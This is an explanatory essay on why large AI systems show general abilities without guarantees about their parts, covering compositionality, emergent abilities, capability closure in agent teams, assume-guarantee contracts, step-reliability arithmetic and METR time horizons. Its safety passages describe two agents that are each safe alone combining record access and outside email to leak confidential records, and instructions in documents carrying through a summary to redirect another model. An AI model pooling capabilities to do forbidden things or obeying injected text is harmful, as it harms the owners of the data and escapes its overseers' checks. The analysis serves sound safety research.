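# Explaining General Intelligence in Large AI Systems Without Guarantees About Their Parts

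## What it means for a part to keep its properties in a whole

Systems engineering, the discipline of designing things made of many interacting parts, relies on the maxim that "if the parts work, and the interfaces between the parts work", the whole works too. *Core and Periphery as Closed-System Precepts for Engineering General Intelligence* (Cody, Shadab and colleagues, 2022) describes how engineers apply it: they split a system into components, write a requirement for each, assign each to the relevant specialists, and put the results together, testing as they go. This assumes that a component keeps the properties it had on the test bench after assembly. For example, a pump that delivers ten litres a minute alone should deliver the same amount in the engine.

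Large AI systems are developed differently. A language model is a program that assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), given the text so far. Most are transformers, neural networks whose layers contain attention heads, units that select which earlier tokens matter for the current one. The network's weights, also called parameters, start as random numbers, and training adjusts billions of them to improve its predictions. Nobody specifies what any single weight must do. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, contrasts this with a car, where a mechanic can replace a failed part with an identical one, and describes a new model's abilities as "discovered, not designed". As models grow, they gain abilities, from arithmetic to programming, even though no engineer can certify the parts that produce them.

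Strictly read, the maxim does not rule this out, because it gives only a sufficient condition for a working whole. A whole that does not meet the condition may work for other reasons, but those reasons must then be identified, since the usual engineering explanation does not apply.

Here, a component is any part of a system that can be described on its own, such as a weight, an attention head, a skill, one step of a task, a model, or an agent. Composition is the joining of components into a system, including how they are connected. A component-level guarantee is a statement about one component that holds in every case within stated conditions. "This step is right 99 times in 100" is not a guarantee, because it describes an average.

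General intelligence needs a working definition too, and researchers do not agree on one. Cody and colleagues list several, including performance summed over a set of tasks and weighted by complexity. This section uses a simpler version of that definition, competence over a broad and open range of tasks, where "open" means that nobody fixed the list in advance. A system can have this kind of competence and still fail at any particular task. General intelligence is therefore a matter of average performance, so explaining it may require something weaker than guarantees about the parts.

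### Three claims inside the maxim

People who appeal to the maxim tend to conflate three claims. The first, *preservation*, is that each component keeps its own property inside the whole. The second, *compositionality*, is that one can compute a property of the whole from the same property of the components. The third, *guarantee transfer*, is that a guarantee on every component yields a guarantee on the whole.

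A small circuit shows the difference between the first two. When a coil of one millihenry, a capacitor of one microfarad and a resistor are connected in series, the circuit responds most strongly to an alternating voltage of about 5,000 cycles a second, its resonance frequency. This property is new to the whole, since none of the three parts has a resonance frequency. The coil still has its inductance of one millihenry, the capacitor its capacitance of one microfarad and the resistor its resistance, just as before they were connected.

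Reich (2016), in *Composition, Cooperation, and Coordination of Computational Systems*, gives the formal version. Let $S_1,\dots,S_n$ be systems, let $comp$ be the operation that joins them, and let $\alpha$ be a property, meaning a rule that assigns a value to a system. The property is compositional if there is a function $comp_\alpha$ such that

$$\alpha(comp(S_1,\dots,S_n)) = comp_\alpha(\alpha(S_1),\dots,\alpha(S_n)).$$

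In other words, measuring the whole gives the same result as measuring the parts and combining the measurements. Mass meets this condition, with addition as $comp_\alpha$. Resonance frequency does not, because the coil and the capacitor have no values of $\alpha$ to combine. Reich calls a property of this second kind "emergent", but the parts still determine it completely through their other properties. The resonance frequency is $1/(2\pi\sqrt{LC})$, where $L$ is the coil's inductance and $C$ is the capacitor's capacitance.

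For a neural network, the same definition gives different answers for different properties. Let $\alpha$ be the function from a layer's input numbers to its output numbers. For layers in sequence, $comp_\alpha$ applies one function after another, and the equation holds exactly. Anyone who has all the weights can therefore calculate what the network will do with a given input. Now let $\alpha$ be the share of three-digit additions answered correctly. A middle layer can't do addition problems on its own, so it has no score, and the equation fails for the same reason as with the coil. We therefore lack a way to derive the abilities of the whole from the abilities of the parts.

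Guarantees about components can fail to carry over to the whole system even when no component changes. Suppose two programs each need files A and B, and each is guaranteed to finish if every file it requests eventually becomes available. One program locks A and then requests B, while the other locks B and then requests A. Each always finishes when run alone, but when they run together, each can end up holding one file and waiting forever for the other. Both guarantees are still true, but they apply only if the requested files become available, which now depends on the other program. Security is similar. Reich (2018) notes in *Two limitations of our knowledge of quality* that the security of a composed system generally does not depend only on the security of its components.

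Cody and colleagues think that AI makes this problem worse. Traditional engineering keeps a component's inputs separate from its outputs, so that the conditions of its guarantee don't change. An AI system acts on its environment and so changes its own later inputs. They conclude that engineers should treat intelligence as a property of the relation between a system and its environment. The argument is conceptual and includes no experiments. It seems more persuasive for an agent working for hours on a live computer than for a model answering a single question.

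Some properties of a network's parts can still be guaranteed. Cody and colleagues separate a system's core, the elements that stay the same over time, from its periphery, the elements that change. The operations that pass information from layer to layer belong to the core, and engineers can hold them to requirements in the ordinary way. For example, an attention head distributes its attention over the earlier tokens in shares that sum to one, whatever the training data were. The learned weights belong to the periphery. Cody and colleagues point out that the functional specification of a deep network is nearly the same across an enormous number of applications, while the results people want from it vary greatly. The guarantees therefore cover only what all such networks have in common, and explaining why one network can do arithmetic requires knowing something about its learned weights.

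These distinctions make the puzzle somewhat less paradoxical. An ability that only the whole has is a counterexample to compositionality for that ability. Like the circuit, it is consistent with preservation. It is also consistent with guarantee transfer, because the learned parts had no guarantee to transfer.

### What grows when a model grows

Researchers usually measure a language model by its loss, the average penalty it pays for giving the actual next token a low probability. A scaling law is an empirical formula that gives this loss from the model's size, its data or its computing budget. The best-known one comes from Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, a DeepMind study:

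$$L(N,D) = 1.69 + \frac{406.4}{N^{0.34}} + \frac{410.7}{D^{0.28}}$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of training tokens. The constant 1.69 estimates the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because text is never fully predictable. The other two terms are the excess loss from the model's limited size and from training on a finite amount of text.

These constants are now outdated, and the original fit was poor. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) reconstructed 240 of the data points from a published plot and traced the problem partly to a fitting procedure that stopped too early and partly to rounding. Its own fit has a floor of 1.82 and exponents of 0.35 and 0.37. For Chinchilla, the 70-billion-parameter model that DeepMind trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, the old and new constants predict almost the same loss, 1.94 and 1.97. But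 they differ substantially on the excess above the floor, which is the only part of the loss that training can reduce. The old constants put it at about 0.25 and the new ones at about 0.16. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that the formula's predictions get worse as they are extrapolated to larger computing budgets. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats a scaling law as a local empirical model, not a universal theorem.

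With those reservations, the regularity is real, though odd from an engineer's point of view. It depends on the weights only through their number, describes no individual component, and predicts an average over a large amount of text.

It also doesn't predict which tasks a model will be able to do. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. Their definition compares models of different sizes, while Reich's compares a whole with its parts. On the plots they collected, performance stays close to random guessing up to some scale and then rises well above it. On a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero over several orders of magnitude of training compute, until the version with 13 billion parameters.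 The scores of Google's LaMDA models jumped at 68 billion parameters, so the threshold doesn't depend on the task alone.

Another of their cases shows how people can misjudge why a model lacks an ability. The largest GPT-3 model, given one example, did no better than chance on Word in Context, a test of understanding word meanings. Its developers suspected the architecture or the training objective and suggested a different design. Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters and no such redesign, later scored above chance. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that researchers still disagree about whether jumps like these are real or come from how the tasks are scored.

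### Properties that merely add up

Compositionality is a yes-or-no matter, but in *Aggregate, composed, and evolved systems* (2006), the philosopher of biology William Wimsatt gives a finer test for when a whole is nothing more than the sum of its parts. An "aggregative" property must meet four conditions: it survives swapping parts, it changes only in amount when parts are added or removed, it survives taking the system apart and reassembling it, and it involves no cooperation or inhibition between the parts. The mass of a heap of stones meets all four, and it is the only truly aggregative property in Wimsatt's table of examples. Kistler points out in *The Material Mind* that even mass is not quite additive, because a solid weighs very slightly less than its separate atoms.

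Wimsatt does not discuss neural networks, but the conditions are easy to apply to them. For a trained network that can do three-digit addition, the property could be its accuracy on that task.

*Swapping* weights at random between positions changes the function that the network computes, and enough swaps leave the network unable to add. Moving a neuron elsewhere in its layer along with all its incoming and outgoing connections is harmless, but this only renames the positions. Wimsatt finds the same pattern in amplifiers wired partly in series and partly in parallel, where one can interchange units only within groups defined by the wiring.

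*Size.* A stone arch fails this condition because it falls when it loses one stone. For networks, the answer depends on what one measures. Loss nearly passes, but a scaling law compares networks trained separately at each size, whereas Wimsatt means adding parts to an existing system. The abilities on Wei and colleagues' list appear to fail, subject to the dispute about scoring. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a clearer failure, in which a transformer needs a minimum number of layers to solve a retrieval task of a given difficulty.

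*Reassembly.* Four ideal amplifiers in a row multiply a signal by $A_1A_2A_3A_4$, and the product is the same if an engineer first joins them into two pairs. If the network is cut in half, neither half can add, so there are no partial accuracies to combine. Rejoining the halves in the original order makes the network work again, but it does so by restoring the old organisation, and an aggregative property does not depend on how the parts are organised.

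*Interaction.* Kistler's example is haemoglobin, whose four subunits bind oxygen more easily together than they would apart. The layers of a network also interact, since each works on what the layers before it have produced, with non-linear steps in between. Without those steps, a plain stack of layers would be equivalent to a single linear operation, and the extra depth would add no new kinds of function.

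So accuracy at addition is about as far from mass as a property can be. That is less remarkable than it sounds, because most of the cases in Wimsatt's table, including rock piles and real amplifiers, also fail his tests, and all of them have ordinary mechanical explanations. Wimsatt worries more about properties that roughly add up under special conditions, because researchers later forget the conditions. This mistake is easy to make with networks. The attention heads within one layer add their outputs together in that single step, but this does not give each head a fixed share of the final answer. An experimenter who deletes one head and records the drop in accuracy has measured its effect with all the others present. The drops for two heads deleted separately need not add up to the drop when both are deleted together.

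## How combining parts creates abilities that no part has

Two components tested together may show behaviour that neither gave any sign of when tested separately. Adam and Dahleh (2019) give this mismatch a general mathematical form in *Generativity and Interactional Effects*. They mainly wanted to explain cascades, such as power cuts that spread through a grid, but the same mathematics applies when the new behaviour is a useful ability.

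### Joining first or observing first

One of the two ingredients of their theory is an operation called the join, which combines systems $s$ and $s'$ into a system $s \vee s'$. The order and grouping of joins must not matter, and joining a system to itself must change nothing. Merging two lists of rules meets these conditions, because a rule on both lists counts only once. Stacking the layers of a neural network meets them only if the description of each layer includes its position, because otherwise the order of the layers matters.

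The other ingredient is an observation map, $\varphi$, which keeps some facts about a system and leaves out the rest. In the examples below the facts come as sets, so pooling two observations means taking their union. A generative effect is a case in which

$$\varphi(s \vee s') \neq \varphi(s) \vee \varphi(s').$$

The left side is what one observes after joining the systems, and the right side is what one gets by observing each system alone and pooling the observations. Adam and Dahleh also require that enlarging a system never removes anything that was observed, and that every possible observation has a simplest system that would account for it.

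One of their examples has three nodes, all linked to each other and all white at the start. Each node has a threshold. It turns black once at least that many of its neighbours are black, and then stays black. A node with threshold zero turns black on its own. Joining two such systems means keeping the lower of the two thresholds at each node. The observation is the set of nodes that are black at the end.

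| System | Left | Middle | Right | Black at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 3 | 1 | none |
| B | 0 | 2 | 2 | left |
| A joined to B | 0 | 2 | 1 | all three |

In A, no node turns black, because none has threshold zero. In B, the left node turns black, but the other two each need two black neighbours and have only one. In the joined system, the left node turns black by B's rule. The right node then turns black by A's rule, which requires only one black neighbour. The middle node now has the two black neighbours that B's rule requires, so it turns black too. Pooling the results of running A and B separately would have given only the left node.

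The example also fails Reich's condition for a compositional property, which allows the measurements to be combined in any way, not just pooled. Let C be a system in which every node has threshold three, which a node with two neighbours can never reach. Neither A nor C ends with a black node, so they give the same observation. But joining A to B turns all three nodes black, while joining C to B leaves only the left node black. No formula can therefore calculate the joined result from only the parts' final black nodes.

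Joining systems can also remove restrictions that each has on its own. In another of Adam and Dahleh's examples, a system is a set of rules for rewriting a string of letters, starting from *ab*. One system can double a letter or shorten a repeated one, so it produces only strings in which every *a* comes before every *b*. The other can swap an adjacent *a* and *b*, so it produces only *ab* and *ba*. Together, the two systems produce every string with at least one *a* and one *b*, including *baab*, which neither can produce alone.

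### The effect depends on what one observes

If an observer of the three-node systems records only the thresholds and not the colours, there is no generative effect, because the lower-of-two rule gives the joined thresholds exactly. In this example, there is also no effect if the observer looks only at the left node, which is white in A, black in B and black in the joined system. Adam and Dahleh point out that the effect vanishes when one observes everything and when one observes nothing. They therefore consider it "ill-posed" to describe a system as having generative effects without saying what one observes.

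The same goes for a neural network: an observer who records weights finds no generative effect, while one who records which problems each part can solve does find one. This doesn't make the ability an illusion. Once someone has chosen $\varphi$, the inequality either holds or it doesn't, and the middle node really does turn black. (Whether a gain looks sudden can also depend on how one scores it, but that concerns the shape of a curve across model sizes.)

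*A Categorical Framework for Quantifying Emergent Effects in Network Topology* (Li, Pardo Guerra and colleagues, 2023) applies the inequality to AI models. It treats $s$ and $s'$ as two smaller models, the join as a method of merging them into a larger one, and $\varphi$ as the abilities of each model. It then relates the difference between the two sides of the inequality to the abilities that Wei and colleagues found only in larger models.

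The connection seems to be little more than an analogy. Developers generally train a large model as a single network, so there is no separate $s$ and $s'$ to observe. Li and colleagues warn that one must choose the join and the observation carefully, and their first illustration shows how easily this goes wrong. It uses averaging as the join, but the result depends on how the values are grouped. Averaging 0 and 4, and then averaging the result with 8, gives 5, whereas averaging 0 with the average of 4 and 8 gives 3.

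### How much one must record about each part

If the final colours leave out too much, one can record for each system the map $f$ from any set of nodes painted black at the start to the set that is black at the end. A companion paper, *On the mathematical structure of cascade effects and emergent phenomena* (Adam and Dahleh, 2019), proves that one can compute the joined system's map by applying $f_A$ and $f_B$ in turn until nothing changes. If no nodes start black, $f_B$ gives the left node, $f_A$ adds the right one, and $f_B$ then adds the middle one.

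We can reach the same answer faster by looking at stable sets, which are sets of black nodes that the system adds nothing to. A has four stable sets, which are none, right alone, left and right, and all three. B has two, which are left alone and all three. A set is stable in the joined system exactly when it is stable in both A and B, so the joined system's only stable set is all three. Adam, Dahleh and Ozdaglar (2015), in *Towards an Algebra for Cascade Effects*, prove that the stable sets determine such a map completely, so they can replace the map as a record of the system.

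The parts determine the whole here, much as the coil and the capacitor determine the resonance frequency. But to work out what the whole will do, we need to know how each part responds to surroundings it did not have when it ran alone. For example, A would turn the right node black if the left one were black, but we never see this when A runs by itself.

A complete record of this kind can be enormous, since 20 nodes already have more than a million possible starting sets. Adam and Dahleh therefore look for smaller ones. Suppose that graph $G$ links node $a$ to node $b$, and graph $H$ links $b$ to $c$. Neither contains a path from $a$ to $c$, but the joined graph does. They give each node $i$ its own direction $e_i$ in a space, and represent a link between $i$ and $j$ by the difference $e_i - e_j$. A path from $a$ to $c$ exists exactly when the links can add up to $e_a - e_c$, as they do here:

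$$(e_a - e_b) + (e_b - e_c) = e_a - e_c.$$

Let $I_G$ and $I_H$ be the spaces that the links of each graph generate, and let $E$ be the space that $e_a$ and $e_c$ generate. If neither graph has the path alone, joining them creates it exactly when

$$\dim\big[(I_G + E) \cap (I_H + E)\big] \neq \dim\big[(I_G \cap I_H) + E\big].$$

In the example, the left side is 3 and the right side is 2, so a path appears. If $H$ merely repeated the link from $a$ to $b$, both sides would be 3 and no path would appear. The calculation doesn't require knowing every link in either graph, because any two graphs with the same connected pieces generate the same space.

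This result is encouraging for predicting a whole from its parts, but Adam and Dahleh add that the savings vary. In some cases, they expect nearly everything the observation leaves out to matter. Nobody has found a similarly compact record for the parts of a large trained network that would predict its abilities.

### Abilities with several preconditions

*Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) applies similar mathematics to AI agents, programs in which a model uses software tools to carry out tasks. The paper describes an agent by its set of capabilities, such as searching for flights or reading a customer's profile. Under each rule, certain capabilities together make others available, but only when the agent has all of the required ones.

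Spera's running example is an agent that books a trip to Paris. To find the best combination of prices, it needs the user's profile, a flight search and a hotel search, and no two are enough. The agent starts with two capabilities, understanding the request and reading the profile. After five rounds of applying the rules, it has twelve, including a discounted package that requires a flight booking, a hotel booking and an insurance quote.

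The closure of a set $A$, written $cl(A)$, is everything that one can reach from $A$ in this way. More exactly, it is the smallest set that contains $A$ and to which no rule can add anything. The smallest interesting case has three capabilities, $u_1$, $u_2$ and $f$, and one rule, that $u_1$ and $u_2$ together give $f$. Then

$$cl(\{u_1\}) = \{u_1\}, \quad cl(\{u_2\}) = \{u_2\}, \quad cl(\{u_1,u_2\}) = \{u_1,u_2,f\}.$$

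For example, $u_1$ could be access to confidential records, $u_2$ the ability to send email outside the company, and $f$ the ability to leak the records. An agent with only $u_1$ or only $u_2$ can't leak the records by email, but two agents with one ability each can do it together. If $f$ is forbidden, this is an instance of Spera's central theorem, that two agents can each be safe alone but unsafe together.

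Closure obeys three axioms. The closure of a set contains everything in that set, so $A \subseteq cl(A)$. Enlarging the starting set never shrinks its closure, so $A \subseteq B$ implies $cl(A) \subseteq cl(B)$. Applying closure a second time adds nothing, so $cl(cl(A)) = cl(A)$. The maps in the three-node example obey the same axioms, and logical deduction does too, with premises in place of capabilities. Adam and colleagues trace the axioms to the logician Alfred Tarski's work in the 1930s.

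The second axiom separates what carries over to the whole from what may not. Both $A$ and $B$ are subsets of $A \cup B$, so

$$cl(A) \cup cl(B) \subseteq cl(A \cup B).$$

If either agent can do something, the team can do it too, so "can do" properties are preserved when agents are joined. But the axioms don't require the two sides to be equal, so the team may also be able to do things that neither agent could. "Cannot do" properties may therefore be lost, and $f$ is an example of one that is.

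In this model, new abilities contradict the idea that parts keep their properties only when those properties are inabilities. The whole gains a new ability exactly when an inability shared by all its parts fails to carry over. If parts combine into new abilities, a designer can't rely on every "cannot do" result from testing the parts to hold for the whole.

### How far the theorem reaches

Spera concludes that an architecture which checks only its components has no guarantee of safety, however careful their design. That is too strong, because it depends on what the checks report. The axioms also imply that

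$$cl(A \cup B) = cl\big(cl(A) \cup cl(B)\big).$$

An auditor can't tell whether a team is safe just from knowing that each agent was judged safe. With the rules and a full list of what each agent can reach, the auditor can pool the lists, apply the rules again and get the exact answer. Spera's method, which lists the smallest unsafe combinations in advance and compares each team with that list, also works, but the list can be long. If $f$ needs 20 intermediate capabilities and each has two possible sources, there are over a million such combinations.

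The paper also claims that the failure can't occur if every rule has just one precondition. This is right if all agents share one list of rules, because anything the team reaches then follows along a single chain from one starting capability, which some agent already had. But agents may have their own rules. In one of Adam and Dahleh's examples, one system has arrows from node 1 to 2 and from 3 to 4, and the other has arrows from 2 to 3 and from 4 to 1. Alone, each connects two ordered pairs of nodes. Together, the arrows form a circle that leads from any node to any other, so they connect all twelve pairs. Two agents can therefore achieve something new without joint preconditions if one can find a password and the other can use it.

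Another of Spera's theorems, that a capability adds less to an agent that already has more, fails on the paper's own smallest case. An agent with nothing gains only $u_2$ when $u_2$ is added, but an agent with $u_1$ gains both $u_2$ and $f$. Joint preconditions can thus produce increasing returns, which is arguably more useful for explaining growth in ability than the theorem would have been.

Spera concedes that the basic mathematics is old. Statements of the form "if all of these hold, then that holds" are Horn clauses, the basis of logic programming, and computer scientists already knew that pooling two sets of them can yield conclusions that neither set yields alone. Security specialists have studied for decades how attackers combine minor permissions into a major one. Spera adds an application to AI agents and some evidence about how often joint preconditions occur.

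That evidence comes from 900 recorded tool-use traces, 500 from the public collection ToolBench and 400 from another, TaskBench. Spera found at least one joint precondition in 42.6% of them (95% confidence interval 39.4 to 45.8%), with rates of 47.4% for ToolBench and 36.5% for TaskBench. TaskBench includes labels showing which steps depend on which. For ToolBench, Spera used an automatic rule, and two people labelled a tenth of the traces by hand. They agreed well with each other, scoring 0.81 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Their agreement doesn't measure how often the automatic rule was right. Spera planned to repeat the measurement on two more collections, but the paper has no results from them.

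Spera also ran several planning programs on the traces with joint preconditions, and counted a violation whenever a program started a step with only some of its preconditions met. The baseline, a simple workflow planner, committed violations in 38.2% of cases when parallel steps finished at different times. Spera's planner never did, but its design makes such violations impossible, so that result only confirms that the code works. The sample sizes are confusing, because the paper describes the traces with uneven timing as 280 from ToolBench, but a rate of 47.4% implies that only 237 ToolBench traces had a joint precondition.

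Taken at face value, the numbers show that real tasks often need several things at once and that a careless planner gets this wrong. They don't test how much the theorem matters in practice. Testing that would require combining agents that each lack a dangerous ability and measuring how often the team has it.

The model also assumes that abilities never interfere with each other, so a capability remains available once an agent has reached it, just as black nodes stay black. The argument that "can do" properties survive when parts are joined depends entirely on this assumption. The two programs that can block each other by locking files violate it, and experiments with interfering skills show that trained networks can too.

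Safety then depends on what a system can reach, so an agent that could leak records counts as unsafe even if it never does. An agent that does damage by using a permitted tool badly still counts as safe.

The more serious limitation for explaining general intelligence is that a rule in the model always fires when its preconditions are present, which amounts to a guarantee about each part. The model explains how dependable parts can produce abilities that none of them has, but a language model's skills aren't dependable in this sense. Spera lists rules that fire only with some probability as an open problem.

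### Contracts that let guarantees carry over

Engineers can use assume-guarantee reasoning to carry guarantees from parts to wholes, even when the parts affect one another. Spera counts this method among the closest relatives of the capability model and traces it to work by Cliff Jones in 1983. Each component gets a contract that pairs an assumption about what it will receive from its surroundings with a guarantee about what it will deliver as long as the assumption holds. An engineer who joins two components must check that each one's guarantee satisfies the other's assumption.

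Suppose two components each output half of the last number they received, plus one. Each has a contract that its outputs will stay between 0 and 2 if its inputs do. If each component's output becomes the other's input and both outputs start at 0, every number in the system will stay between 0 and 2 forever. The contract permits an input of 10 to produce an output of 6, but neither component ever receives a 10 in this system.

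The argument looks circular, because each guarantee depends on the other. It works because it moves forward one step at a time. Let $A_i(t)$ mean that component $i$'s assumption has held up to step $t$, and let $G_i(t)$ mean the same for its guarantee. The engineer must establish that

- $G_1(0)$ and $G_2(0)$ are true;
- $A_i(t)$ implies $G_i(t+1)$ for each component;
- $G_1(t)$ implies $A_2(t)$, and $G_2(t)$ implies $A_1(t)$.

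If both guarantees have held through some step, then both assumptions have too, so both guarantees also hold at the next step. Since the guarantees hold at the start, they hold at every step.

This scheme doesn't work for guarantees that something will eventually happen. In the example of the locked files, each program will finish and release its file if the other eventually releases its own. Each guarantee would satisfy the other's assumption, but each program waits for the other to go first, so neither file is ever released.

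To write a contract, an engineer therefore has to identify every channel through which the components can affect each other, state the assumptions precisely enough to check them, and show that the guarantee holds for every input that meets those assumptions. In Adam and Dahleh's terms, a contract is a partial record of what lies behind the observation, because it describes how a component responds to a range of surroundings, including some in which it was never tested.

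Contracts would also expose the problem in Spera's smallest case. The statement that the first agent never reaches $f$ is true only if nothing supplies $u_2$. Once the contract includes that assumption, adding the second agent violates it, and the engineer finds out before running the pair. Spera argues that the theorem differs from a contract failure because neither agent breaks its guarantee. That is true, but the check on joining is meant to catch mismatched assumptions. Spera also draws a better distinction, which is that contracts test a fixed design against a property someone chose in advance, whereas closure gives everything that a growing set of capabilities could reach.

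Learned components rarely meet the terms of a contract. Suppose one language model summarises documents and another answers questions from the summaries. The first model's contract would have to define which documents are acceptable, but nobody knows how to define "ordinary English prose" exactly. It would also have to guarantee a good summary of every such document, whereas testing yields only a success rate, such as 97 good summaries in 100. The second model's assumption would have to cover every summary the first might write, including the bad ones.

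The channel between the models is also hard to specify. Text can contain instructions as well as information, so a sentence in a document may end up in the summary and change what the second model does. Further training can also alter a model's behaviour on inputs unrelated to the new training data, so a contract from before the training would no longer be trustworthy.

It is much easier to write contracts for the conventional software around a model. For instance, a program that blocks every payment above a fixed limit can keep its guarantee whatever the model requests, as long as all payments go through it. Such a program can prevent particular kinds of damage, but it doesn't help the model plan a trip or write code. Engineers mostly know the success rates of the components behind those abilities.

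## How steady gains in single steps become sharp gains in whole tasks

Success rates can explain a good deal even without guarantees. Suppose a task has $n$ steps, a model gets each step right with probability $p$, and one wrong step ruins the result. Suppose also that the steps are independent, meaning that success at one makes success at another neither more nor less likely. The model then gets two steps right with probability $p \times p$, and the whole task with probability

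$$P(\text{whole task right}) = p^n.$$

| Success rate per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | Steps survived half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 11% | almost 0 | 3 |
| 0.90 | 35% | 0.003% | 7 |
| 0.95 | 60% | 0.6% | 14 |
| 0.99 | 90% | 37% | 69 |
| 0.999 | 99% | 90% | 693 |

The last column comes from solving $p^n = 1/2$, which gives $n = \ln(1/2)/\ln p$, or roughly $0.69/(1-p)$ when errors are rare. A model that makes a tenth as many errors can therefore handle tasks ten times as long, even though the improvement from 99% to 99.9% would barely show on a test of single steps.

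Suppose each model in a series makes half as many errors per step as the one before. As the error rate falls from 10% to 5%, 2.5%, 1.25% and 0.625%, the success rate on a 100-step task rises from almost nothing to 0.6%, 8%, 28% and 53%. On a chart, the ability to do the task seems to appear suddenly, even though performance on each step improved steadily.

But the formula limits how sharp the jump can be. To go from 10% to 90% success on the whole task, a model has to cut its errors per step about twentyfold. Longer tasks become possible later, but the cut they need is almost the same. If step errors shrank only as fast as the size-related part of the excess loss in Hoffmann and colleagues' scaling law, a twentyfold cut would take several thousand times as many parameters. So if success jumps this much between two neighbouring model sizes, either step errors fell much faster than that or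 the jump has some other cause.

### Scoring without partial credit

In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo used this arithmetic to challenge Wei and colleagues' account of emergent abilities. They argued that many sudden gains come from how researchers score answers. If a test counts a sum as right only when every token is right, an answer of $n$ tokens, each right with probability $p$, scores about $p^n$. If researchers instead count wrong tokens, the expected number is $n(1-p)$, which falls in a straight line as $p$ rises. The same answers can therefore show a sudden jump under the first scoring method and steady progress under the second.

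The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes their study. They replotted earlier results with different metrics and better statistics, because small tests often miss rare successes. For example, a model that solves 0.6% of problems will get every question wrong on a 100-question test about 55% of the time. They also analysed BIG-Bench, a large collection of language-model tests, and found that most of its metrics showed no emergent abilities. Finally, they deliberately produced similar jumps in image-processing networks.

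The survey disputes their test for a jump, which divides the total gain across a series of models by the median gain between neighbouring models. If four models score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%, the total gain is 85 points and the median gain is 10 points, so the ratio is 8.5. This is below their cutoff, though most people would call the last gain a jump.

*Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) points out that Schaeffer and colleagues claim only that smoother scores can make the abilities predictable, and don't object to all-or-nothing scores themselves. For many purposes, the all-or-nothing score is the one that matters, since a program with one wrong line may not run and a nearly correct password is useless. A model that becomes able to finish a task has gained a real ability, even if it could already do most of the steps.

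Some jumps remain under smoother scores. Du and colleagues tested this in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), using MMLU and C-Eval, two collections of multiple-choice exam questions. Besides accuracy, they recorded the probability that a model gave to the correct option and the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the right answers. On all three measures, performance improved sharply once training loss fell below a certain threshold. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) also reports discontinuities in continuous measurements taken inside models, which may reflect abrupt learning during training.

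Du and colleagues' result counts against the idea that scoring is the whole explanation, but $p^n$ may still apply. An exam question may require the model to recall a fact and then apply a rule to it, without showing either step in its answer. The probability of the correct option could then behave like a product of hidden success rates. Partial credit would not smooth out this effect, because it only covers steps that appear in the output.

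Fitting a smooth curve to old results is also easier than forecasting new ones. Predicting a whole-task score from $p^n$ requires estimating $p$, the per-step success rate, for a model that doesn't exist yet, and a small error in $p$ can change the prediction a lot. If $p$ turns out to be 98% instead of 99%, success on a 100-step task will be 13% instead of 37%.

### How long a task AI agents can finish

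Measuring whole tasks and extrapolating the results avoids this difficulty. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, does this for agents working mainly on software. It pays skilled professionals to do each task, runs an agent on the same tasks several times, and fits a curve of the agent's success against the time the humans needed. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the human task duration at which the curve predicts the agent will succeed half the time. The horizon measures how difficult the tasks are, not how long the agent works on them.

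In March 2025, the longest horizon was about an hour, and METR found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The doubling time has since fallen to about 3.6 months, according to METR's November report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The best public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

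At least one researcher came close to predicting this. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) revisits a January forecast of 24 hours by the end of 2026, with an 80th percentile of 40 hours. The long-run trend alone implied somewhat less than 20 hours. By March, Cotra thought the forecast was much too conservative, because Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours, though with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66. The November figure of 27 hours is near the original forecast, but the tasks are different, so the match is only weak evidence that the forecast was accurate. The forecast used the trend in whole tasks and did not estimate success at single steps.

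The exact horizons are uncertain. When METR (2026) expanded its tests in January, it had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that doubling times changed by less than 10% under every variation of the analysis, but that a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

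A minute of human work also doesn't always represent the same difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) found that difficulty for AI barely rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Real work may be harder still. According to *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026), extrapolations of METR's horizons at 80% success are 33 times as long as the horizon OpenAI found in its internal work, and 41 times as long as Google's.

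### Is the failure rate constant?

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied the $p^n$ model to METR's data by treating each minute of human work as a step with the same chance of failure. If $h$ is the 50% horizon, the chance of success on a task of length $t$ is

$$S(t) = 2^{-t/h}.$$

Doubling a task's length squares the success rate, so an agent with a 50% chance of finishing one day's work has a 25% chance of finishing two days' work. The model also implies that the 80% horizon should be $\ln(0.8)/\ln(0.5)$, or about 0.32, times the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the 80% horizon was 15 minutes and the 50% horizon was 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise.

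The same formula gives a 99% horizon only one seventieth as long as the 50% horizon, so an agent with a 50% horizon of 27 hours would be 99% reliable only on tasks of up to about 23 minutes. METR doesn't report 99% horizons, because measuring them would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

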